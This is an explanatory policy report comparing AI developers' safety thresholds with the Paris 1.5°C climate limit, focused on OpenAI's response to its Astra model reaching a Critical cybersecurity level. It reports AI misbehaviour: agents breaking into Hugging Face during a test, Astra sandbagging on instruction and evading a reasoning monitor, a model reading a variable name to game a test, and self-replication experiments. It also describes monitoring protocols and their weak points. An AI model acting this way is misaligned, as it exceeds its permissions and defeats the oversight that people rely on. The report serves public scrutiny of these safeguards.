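# What should happen to AI safety thresholds after labs or governments breach them

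## What AI thresholds and climate limits are, and what counts as breaching one

An AI safety threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which the developer of an AI model has promised to add protections, hold back a release or stop training. Most of the large AI companies have published such thresholds since 2023, and governments have written a few into law. Climate policy has had agreed limits for longer. European governments named a maximum for global warming in 1996, almost every government accepted a stricter one in 2015, and the world is now about to exceed it. That history is relevant to AI policymakers, who have only begun to consider whether a threshold should be tightened, replaced or allowed to lapse once a model has crossed it.

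Reaching a threshold is different from breaking a commitment, but much of the argument about thresholds mistakenly treats them as the same. Two announcements from autumn 2026 show the difference. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the higher of the two levels in the company's rules. On 21 October, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called exceeding 1.5°C of warming "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, and by its own account it had done what its rules require. Governments can't say the same of their climate commitments. Their current pledges, even if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, while UNEP's least bad pathway requires a 45% cut.

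### The Paris temperature goal

In Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted on 12 December 2015, the parties aim at holding warming to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and at "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Paris Agreement*, 2016). The first aim is worded as a ceiling and the second as a direction for the parties' work.

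Scientists had not found that danger begins at either number. Early climate models gave roughly 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the economist William Nordhaus used that figure as a rule of thumb in early cost-benefit studies, without claiming it was safe. The figure entered politics in June 1996, when EU environment ministers agreed that average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level" (quoted in DeSmog, 2022). The 2009 Copenhagen summit took it up, and it became the official long-term goal in Cancún a year later.

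The lower limit, 1.5°C, came from the countries with the most to lose. The Alliance of Small Island States was already urging others to adopt it at Copenhagen, according to the University of Leeds' *1.5°C*, and more than 100 vulnerable countries supported it by then, according to Climate Analytics (2015), a research institute. The UN responded with a review in which scientists and country representatives held two years of talks. The review concluded in 2015 that 2°C should be seen as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", rather than a guardrail up to which warming is safe, according to Darby's *2C warming goal is a 'defence line', governments told*. The review's co-facilitators, Fischlin and Zou, explained in their slides that many poor and disadvantaged people would still be at very high risk at 2°C. The reviewers found the evidence for 1.5°C "less robust", but they still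 advised pushing the line as low as possible.

*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes how the demand for a 1.5°C limit arose in the negotiations, before the UN's scientific panel, the IPCC, endorsed it in a special report. The number still has value, but this order of events means that it was a political judgement informed by science. Every AI threshold published so far can fairly be described the same way. Anyone who wants to move the climate limit can truthfully say that nothing sudden happens at exactly 1.5°C.

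The Paris Agreement's higher limit, "well below 2°C", has no official definition, and *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C* (Lamboll and Rogelj, 2026) shows how it can loosen while the text stays the same. Policy documents usually translate the phrase into a probability, such as a 66% or 90% chance of staying under 2°C. Suppose planners in 2015 aim for 90%. Because they are unsure how strongly the climate will respond to emissions, they have to leave a wide margin, which puts their central estimate of peak warming at about 1.54°C. By 2060, much of that warming will have happened and been measured. Because the uncertainty will have shrunk, the same 90% chance will permit a peak much closer to 2°C. In one standard climate model, the central estimate for a 66% chance already rose from 1.83°C to 1.85°C between two IPCC assessments. The paper proposes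 fixing the central estimate instead, somewhere between 1.65°C and 1.8°C, so that new knowledge changes the permitted emissions but not the goal.

On this reading, exceeding 1.5°C neither ends the duty to pursue that limit nor puts any particular government in violation. The Paris Agreement does not assign any country a share of the 1.5°C goal, and its requirements for each country are mostly procedural. Each must submit a national pledge every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, and make every new pledge "a progression beyond" the last.

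### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of safety frameworks. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most have the same main components.

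The framework starts with a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the company has to respond. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then runs tests, called evaluations, to see whether a model has reached or is approaching that level. These tests have to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test will underestimate the model's abilities.

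If the model has reached the threshold, the company must put safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run it without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and restricting access for the most sensitive uses. The company also promises not to release the model, or in stricter versions not to continue developing it, until the safeguards are ready.

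Fewer companies have promised to halt deployment or development than have adopted safeguards. METR found that all twelve company frameworks included measures against misuse and eleven included security for model weights, but nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a paper from the industry's own safety body, describes an "if-then" structure in which developers first assess whether a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards, then whether the risk that remains with safeguards is acceptable. Tests can partly answer the first question, but the second is a judgement that depends on what the model is compared with. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2021, or a moving one based on whatever is available now,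 including rivals' models. A fixed baseline may put a careful company at a disadvantage when others are careless, while a moving one can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each release is only slightly worse than the last but the total risk keeps growing. Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones.

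Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are the nearest thing to a common text on AI thresholds. In the copy archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve in the future" if they publish their reasons.

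The Seoul thresholds concern risk after mitigation, while most companies' thresholds concern capability before mitigation. A model can therefore cross a company's capability threshold and still be below the level of risk that the Seoul text calls intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site of discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit, records that several participants raised the difficulty of getting from one kind of threshold to the other. Governments have been slower to name levels of their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* announced that 27 nations had agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, but they did not set any there.

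### Capability, computing power and red lines

Some AI policies set thresholds for computing power rather than ability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

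A capability threshold describes the danger itself. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for instance, applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". No instrument can measure that directly, and two competent testers might disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-defended".

A red line is a behaviour, use or outcome that is meant never to happen, whatever safeguards are in place. For example, the AI Act bans certain forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their conduct and then treats them worse in unrelated settings. No level of security or monitoring makes that lawful. Campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree on other red lines internationally. Companies expect to cross a capability threshold, by contrast, once they have the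 right safeguards. Public debate often uses "red line" for both, so people who thought a threshold was a prohibition are understandably angry when a company crosses it.

### When a crossing is a breach

A threshold or limit is crossed when the measured quantity, whether warming, model ability or computing power, passes it, and breached when someone fails to do what it requires. The Seoul text does not make this distinction, and uses "breached" for a threshold that a model has only reached. The word tends to be used for four different events.

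In the most ordinary case, a model crosses a capability threshold and the response follows, as intended. OpenAI describes Astra's crossing this way. In an earlier post, it gave the same account of June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it expanded testing and added security controls. If the company's own accounts are accurate, no breach occurred, although such models now exist.

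The second possibility is that a model crosses the threshold and the response is missing or late. This is a breach, but what counts as late depends on the exact rule. For a High model, OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development but other safeguards only before deployment. For a Critical model, it requires both during development. A company that secured a Critical model well throughout training, but began monitoring the model's own actions only in the week before launch, would have met the High rule and broken the Critical one, and outsiders who saw only the launch could not tell. The climate case also belongs here, at least in substance, because governments collectively set a limit and the response it required did not come in time to prevent the crossing.

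Violating a red line is also a breach by definition, even if no measured quantity has passed a threshold and the model involved is ordinary. But a harmful event does not necessarily violate a red line. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Safety frameworks exist to prevent events like this, but it violated a red line only if someone had already set one that prohibited it.

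The disputed event is the fourth, in which the developer rewrites the threshold before any model reaches it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026 after Astra had come near the Critical level. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause unilaterally. Defenders of such changes have a reasonable case. Companies wrote their thresholds before anyone had seen the abilities in question, all twelve frameworks that METR studied provide for updates, and the Seoul signatories said openly that their approaches might change. The objection is that a company which decides both where the threshold sits and when to revise it can move the threshold whenever it is about to constrain the company, and so never record a breach. Some rewrites are legitimate, as when the Paris negotiators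 tightened the 2°C limit long before the world reached it. Whether a rewrite is in effect a breach depends on the direction of the change, its timing and the published reasons for it.

### What can follow

A threshold can change in several ways after it is breached, or shortly before. A ratchet is a rule that allows commitments to be revised only towards more protection. Its model is the Paris Agreement's rule on national pledges, under which each pledge must go beyond the one before, and a country may adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". A reset replaces the threshold with a new one that is looser or merely different.

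A benchmark can be reset quietly, as happened in UNEP's 2026 report. UNEP measures an "emissions gap" between what countries have pledged and what a 1.5°C pathway requires. The old pathway assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, which they had not, so UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025 and accepts an overshoot, meaning that warming exceeds the limit temporarily, with the aim of coming back below it. According to UNEP's text, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes on the new pathway and would have been 25 billion on the old one. UNEP had good reason for the change and disclosed both figures, but the change shrank the gap by more than a third without any cut in emissions.

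A line can also lose credibility, so that the people it should bind, and those watching them, stop expecting anyone to act on it. UN bodies have sent mixed signals about 1.5°C. UNEP insists that countries can still keep the Paris goals within reach, but UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a notice of the same report from the UN's information office for Western Europe, says in its heading that the 1.5°C goal "is no longer viable". Seven weeks earlier, when UNEP published a separate study of overshoot, Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) had warned that such messages might encourage apathy.

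Incremental reframing is meant to prevent that loss. It replaces the goal of staying below the line with the principle that every further bit of harm avoided counts. UNEP does this when it writes that every additional fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible change. These responses to a breach can occur together. UNEP's report keeps the old goal, resets the benchmark and reframes the task within a few paragraphs.

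### Where the comparison is weak

Global warming is a single continuous quantity. UNEP uses averages over several decades to judge whether a limit has been crossed, so one hot year does not settle the question, and no government can change the result by switching instruments. AI capability consists of many quantities, and a model may be far past a threshold in cybersecurity but nowhere near one in biology. Companies also track different capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, for example, while Amazon's does not. Some developers rely on benchmark scores, but Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions for their flexibility.

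The parties bound by these thresholds also do most of the measuring. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest, but noted that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". AI policymakers may therefore have to dispute whether a threshold was crossed before they can debate the response, while climate negotiators can go straight to disputing who should cut emissions.

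The harm also arises differently. Each tenth of a degree of warming does damage whether or not anyone responds, so crossing a climate limit is itself part of the harm. A model that crosses a capability threshold inside a well-secured laboratory has not yet hurt anybody, and with good enough safeguards it may never do so. Crossing an AI threshold is therefore less alarming than crossing a climate limit, but breaching one is more alarming, because the safeguards are what prevent the model's abilities from causing harm. Responsibility is also easier to assign for AI, because a single company trains a model, tests it and decides when to release it, whereas nearly two hundred governments share the blame for 1.5°C.

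## Recognising a crossing and responding to it

A threshold has no effect until someone establishes that the climate or an AI model has passed it. Climate scientists do this by averaging temperatures over many years. AI companies run tests and then decide what the results mean. Both methods take time, and what they measure usually keeps rising in the meantime.

### Measuring 1.5°C

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, the usual stand-in for pre-industrial times. The world had not necessarily passed the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, because the limit refers to long-term warming. The agreement names no averaging period, but the IPCC uses 20 years and most scientists follow it. A single year's temperature depends partly on natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming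 of the tropical Pacific that raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024. The WMO's estimate also had a margin of error of ±0.13°C, so 2024 itself may not have exceeded 1.5°C.

The IPCC dates the crossing of a warming limit to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average is above that limit. If the average for 2021 to 2040 were just above 1.5°C, for example, the crossing would be dated to around the end of 2030, but scientists would not have the last measurements until ten years later.

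To shorten the wait, Richard Betts and colleagues at the UK's Met Office proposed in 2023 averaging the latest ten years of measurements with forecasts for the next ten. This gives an immediate answer, but half of it rests on a forecast that a government could dispute if it disliked the result. A single hot year can also be an early sign. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues found in 2025 that the first year above a given level of warming has usually fallen within the 20-year period that averaged that level. If the pattern holds, the world is probably already in the period that will count as the crossing.

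Whichever method scientists choose, they have several records to check against one another. The WMO's figure for 2024 combined six datasets from different institutions.

### Test scores and company judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which OpenAI judged Astra, describes how the company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Testers use the most powerful settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the result comes close to what a determined attacker could get.

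The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. It weighs all available evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

A score therefore prompts a decision but does not settle it. The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, show how much judgement is still needed. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative, and it treated the model as High as a precaution. Astra fell short of the pass marks on all four tests for the Critical level, three of which were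 new. OpenAI called these pass marks preliminary, and it set those for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also retired two older tests for the Critical level. In one, some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the old tests, which were far below the old pass marks, so replacing the tests did not change the outcome. Still, OpenAI chose the tests, set their pass marks and decided when to replace them.

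OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, because better tools or more patient prompting may reveal more capability. As models improve, companies find it harder to show that a low score reflects a weak model rather than a weak test, so their announcements often end with the phrase "cannot rule out". Taking precautions on that basis is a sensible safety rule, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it leaves a poor historical record, because a company can take precautions for months without saying whether the model crossed the threshold.

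Measurement may become harder still if models can hide their abilities. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate AI monitor then read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was failing on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra failed on instruction here, so these results are not evidence that it held back in its real assessments. But the next model to approach a threshold will take the same tests and will be at least as able to fail them deliberately.

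### The dispute over self-replication

AI researchers interviewed for a study published in March 2026 doubted that anyone could define red lines precisely enough to measure them. An earlier dispute over self-replication illustrates the problem. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and proposed a short list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

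That December, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already passed this line. They took two freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and connected each to software that let it run commands on a computer. They told each model to replicate itself, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in half the trials and Qwen in nine out of ten. The Fudan team pointed out that OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, stronger models.

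Critics accepted that the copying had happened but denied that it was the dangerous event. The model's files were already on the machine, and an ordinary script can copy files and start a program. The critics saw the danger in a model that can get its own weights out of a secured server, pay for computers elsewhere and keep running while people try to stop it. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests that split self-replication into steps like these. The best model at the time could do many of them, but the institute did not consider it a credible threat.

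The Fudan experiment also fits the Beijing wording badly. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so a human had arguably approved. Someone concerned only with technical ability could answer that the approval did not change what the models could do. Both positions were defensible because the Beijing scientists had not specified a test for their red line. They had also not specified a response to a crossing. The two models stayed available for anyone to download, and no developer or government was obliged to act on the announcement.

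### What a delay costs

Human-caused warming is now increasing by about 0.27°C per decade. A centred 20-year average confirms that warming has crossed 1.5°C ten years after it happens. At a steady rate, underlying warming will by then have reached about 1.77°C, so a policy that waited for confirmation would start more than halfway from 1.5°C to 2°C.

AI companies assess a model in weeks or months, but AI capabilities change faster than the climate does. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If the trend holds, the best models will be able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the end of a three-month assessment as at the start. After six months the factor is about 3.2, and after a year about ten. By comparison, the extra warming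 during the ten-year wait in the climate case is only 18% of the limit.

The comparison is imperfect because METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. More importantly, the models that improve during an assessment are the version still in training and rivals' models. The finished model being tested does not improve, although testers may find better ways of using it. If the company stops training and restricts its own use of the model during the assessment, it loses money and some of its lead, but the delay adds little danger from that model. If it keeps training, its findings always describe an older model than the one it has. The consequences of slow measurement therefore depend on what the company must do before the result is in.

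According to Constantin, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do.

### Anthropic's precautionary step in May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

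Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one trial, volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not regard this as proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but its framework at the time required it to act as though a model was above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

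ASL-3 had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations as they happen and block help with these weapons. The classifiers covered a narrow range of topics, so most users would notice no difference. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a limit on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems made the weights slow to steal, because the files are so large. Anthropic called the step provisional. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3.

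Anthropic could act quickly because it had written down in advance what ASL-3 required. But about a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised this as weakening the commitment just as it was about to apply. His criticism of the timing seems fair, although the rest of the standard took effect and the company did not use its uncertainty about the model as a reason to wait.

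### What OpenAI's framework required at the Critical level

OpenAI had not written an equivalent standard for its Critical level. An appendix to its 2025 framework gives illustrative safeguards and security controls for High models. For Critical models in cybersecurity, biology or AI self-improvement, the framework's table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

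OpenAI could end such a halt by itself, and on a literal reading it would only have to write the standard without meeting it. The framework's main text is stricter because it requires safeguards during a Critical model's development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as judged by the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that the same phrase defines the High standard and would fit any dangerous level equally well. If so, the framework does not specify how much more protection a Critical model needs than a High one.

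OpenAI knew that this part was unfinished. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, in which it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had not promised the update, but it still had not made it when Astra came up for assessment that August, and the Critical row contained the halt instruction but no standard.

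An earlier revision had changed the threshold. The 2023 version counted a model as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", as quoted in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2025 version replaced that phrase with "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording is easier to satisfy, so in this respect OpenAI had made its rule more cautious. Under both versions, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

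### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI described its response as it went along, mainly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the post "Path to Astra" (1 September) and the system card (3 September). The table shows what they report about the model's training and use.

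| Date in 2026 | Finding about Astra | What OpenAI held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Internal Astra work below the new security requirements | Testing, and Astra work that met the requirements |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads, after a two-week pause in some training | Some Astra training and evaluations, and smaller training runs |
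| 28 August | No new finding | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run and preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | Wide access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions | Public release |

OpenAI tested Astra over a few days, reached its provisional conclusion on the evening of 6 August, and made its first announcement the next day. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model acts through software tools, and said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

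The two-week pause is harder to attribute and may have had little to do with the threshold. It affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, on models that OpenAI intended to release. The post of 18 August gives two reasons for the general slowdown, the earlier security incident and the evidence about Astra. But on 1 September, OpenAI said more specifically that it had paused this training after the incident to secure its training systems.

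OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer. The run was for future versions of Astra, and the company first wanted smaller-scale evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. The threshold probably mattered more here, since OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra work specifically because the model might be Critical. But the company did not separate the two causes, and outsiders can't separate them either.

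OpenAI relied heavily on its own security experts to confirm the crossing. According to the system card, they gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some standard tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

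The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found a similar jump in ability. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Under the 2023 wording, which required exploits across all software, OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra had not crossed the threshold by that route. Even under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could have argued about what "many" and "hardened" meant, but it chose the more cautious interpretation.

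### Which standards OpenAI specified

By mid-August OpenAI required researchers to run code written by the model in stronger isolation from the rest of the company's systems. It required network controls strong enough that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. For Astra, OpenAI also encrypted the saved versions of the model, restricted access to them, and barred internal use until the model passed tests of whether it respects instructions and limits.

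Monitoring was the most expensive item. OpenAI estimated that it takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

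For the public release, OpenAI added safeguards against misuse. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain prohibited cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers received the advanced functions at first. The company judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it based its case for release on them rather than on the framework's marginal-risk clause.

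These are real requirements, and some of them are demanding. The posts of August and early September describe what OpenAI did for Astra and report its conclusion that this was enough, but they contain nothing that OpenAI identifies as its Critical standard. A written standard would let an outsider check whether the next Critical model has the same protection. Without one, an outsider can only compare that model's safeguards with Astra's and ask about any differences.

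OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the safeguards. Much of its monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning. Testers told Astra to attack a planted target. When they also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught noticeably fewer of the attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide them. A monitor that also checked the model's actions caught them all. OpenAI also found that Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

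### The promised rewrite

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI used mild language for the revision of its framework, promising to "evolve" it to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress, now that models were approaching or reaching levels the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

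On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, offered some early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework. It has since proposed successive thresholds. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview arranged by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

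OpenAI was supposed to rewrite its Preparedness Framework before crossing the framework's highest threshold, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after it released a model at that level.

### Whether the threshold worked or bent

There is a good case that the threshold worked. OpenAI acted when it only suspected a crossing, told the public within a day, and accepted delays and a large bill for computing power. It then declared Astra Critical on evidence it could have disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, wrote that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down over what its own AI could do. OpenAI might have tightened security after the incident anyway, but the Critical level gave it a specific reason to apply the strictest rules to Astra and gave outsiders a public description to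 judge its behaviour against.

The opposite reading rests on the word "halt". OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest. It restarted the largest run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days after the confirmation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging releases but neither was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the softer word "pacing". Critics have also alleged that the release broke California law.

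There is also some doubt about who was applying the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Without more detail, the report is weak evidence about how carefully the company assessed Astra, but it does show how little outsiders can verify about the people who make these decisions.

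One defence of OpenAI's conduct is that the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate standards, and that its August requirements were those standards. This is plausible for security, where OpenAI said it had "defined" stronger requirements and made work on Astra wait for them. It is less convincing for the safeguards as a whole, because the company never said which safeguards a Critical model must have.

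The other defence is that the halt did not apply until 1 September, when OpenAI first found that Astra had reached the Critical level. That may be the correct reading of the table, but it would make the clause nearly useless, because a company could keep training a suspected Critical model for as long as it kept testing it. Three months of testing is a long time at the current pace of AI development. The framework's main text supports the opposite reading, because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical. Anthropic's 2025 rule was better on this point because uncertainty alone triggered the full set of safeguards.

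On balance, the Critical threshold worked well as an alarm but less well as a rule. It led OpenAI to slow down and spend money before the company was certain that the threshold had been crossed, which is more than governments collectively did as warming approached 1.5°C. But OpenAI only worked out how much to stop, and for how long, in August, when a valuable model was already at stake. The clause was written in advance so that these decisions would be made before that point.

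Astra was also a fairly easy test of the clause, because OpenAI needed only 27 days to go from suspicion to release. At METR's rate, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about a fifth in that time. If the safeguards had taken six months to build, the horizon would have roughly tripled while OpenAI held its largest run, and its rivals would have had those six months to overtake it.

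## Tightening the rules after a crossing

The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement knew their first pledges were too weak to meet its temperature goal, so they also agreed to strengthen them on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for the same purpose. Both treaties are useful precedents for AI companies, which reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks but seldom promise that the revisions will make them stricter.

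### The Paris pledge cycle

Every five years, each country sets its own target in a pledge called a "nationally determined contribution", and it reports on its emissions and progress between pledges. Two years before each round of pledges, governments complete a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the temperature goal but does not grade individual countries. The first stocktake ended in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. Countries were supposed to take the stocktake into account in their pledges for 2035, which were due in 2025.

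The Paris Agreement's rule that each pledge must go beyond the last is weaker than it sounds. The treaty says each new pledge "will" go further, where binding duties normally use "shall", and no official body can reject a pledge that falls short. OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* describes the ratchet as relying on peer pressure rather than enforcement, unlike the earlier Kyoto Protocol, which had a formal penalty for missed targets.

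Because countries choose how to express their targets, they can also weaken a pledge without appearing to. In 2020, Brazil repeated its promise to cut emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030. But it adopted a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions, so the same percentage allowed it to emit roughly 400 million tonnes more in 2030. Brazil corrected this three years later, after a change of government.

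### What the pledges have achieved

Most countries missed the deadline for the 2025 round of climate pledges. Only 13 of the 195 parties had filed by the original February deadline. The UN then asked for pledges by September, and 64 parties, less than a third, had filed by the end of that month, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Report: UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*. Sixty of the countries that had filed or announced pledges produced 63% of global emissions, Carbon Brief reported. Only 13 countries, with less than 1% of emissions, had strengthened their 2030 targets. By October 2026, about two thirds of countries had filed.

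Projected warming has still fallen since 2015. At the time of the Paris summit, UNEP expected warming of 3–3.5°C by 2100, the baseline in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's newest report projects 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and 2.8°C if they only continue current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

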